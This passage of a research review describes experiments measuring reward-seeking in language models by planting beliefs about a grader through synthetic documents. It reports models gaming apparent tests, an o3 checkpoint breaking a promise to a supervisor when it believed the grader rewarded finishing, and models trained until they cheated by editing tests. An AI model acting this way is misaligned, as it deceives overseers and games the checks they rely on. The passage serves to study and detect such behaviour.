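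Prompts that put honesty and reward in conflict can help, but a capable model may recognise them as tests. Højmark and colleagues found models that noticed a stated conflict between the grader and the user, then sided with the user because they thought the test would reward that. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader without mentioning the grader in the prompt.

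### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To give the model a belief, they trained it on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on that information, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

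Changing one belief at a time did not work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents describing a certain coding style as preferred under European law. It concluded that the leadership must support European law and adopted the style, so the measurement did not show which authority the model was trying to please.

The final design sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

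gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − logit(rate of f when users prefer f)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and zero if it ignores both or weighs them equally. Measuring the gap in log odds keeps it comparable when a style is already very rare or very common.

Højmark and colleagues used three choices of Python style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They paired four authorities, which were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, a control expected to matter little. For each starting model, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for every combination of six authority pairs, three styles and two directions. Each was trained on about 20 million tokens of documents.

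They applied this to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was set against. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the four main tests.

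They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
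|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on which documents it had read. The difference appeared again in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify reports. The absolute rates are harder to interpret, since both sets of documents made the early checkpoint much more honest, probably because they mention honesty so often. This affects comparisons between the two columns less, because both sets discuss honesty.

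### How far to trust the belief experiments

Højmark and colleagues also planted known preferences by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Weak training is a plausible explanation, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well. Even so, the method can miss a deliberately planted preference.

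A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. For one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately judged that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate this result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on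 a new model is ambiguous in this way, because they had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. The absence of a gap in ordinary Olmo would mean little unless the same documents produced a large gap in a version trained to please its grader.

It is also unclear when to expect training to produce reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes it more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a habit that earns reward in one may be useless in another. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and could help test such claims.

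A researcher could use the same design on a flagged domain. Suppose a policy writes unusually long medical answers, and edits confirm that length itself raises its internal reward. The researcher trains one copy on documents in which the reward model favours long medical answers and patients want short ones, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The researcher should then compare the lengths of the copies' answers rather than their log-ratios, because training on documents also changes token probabilities, which would distort the log-ratio. If the copies average 380 and 240 tokens in medical advice but differ by only 10 tokens in chat, the policy's medical answers depend on what it believes the reward model favours. If both average 310 tokens in medical advice and can correctly answer questions about the documents, the preference for length is probably a habit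 that no longer depends on such beliefs.
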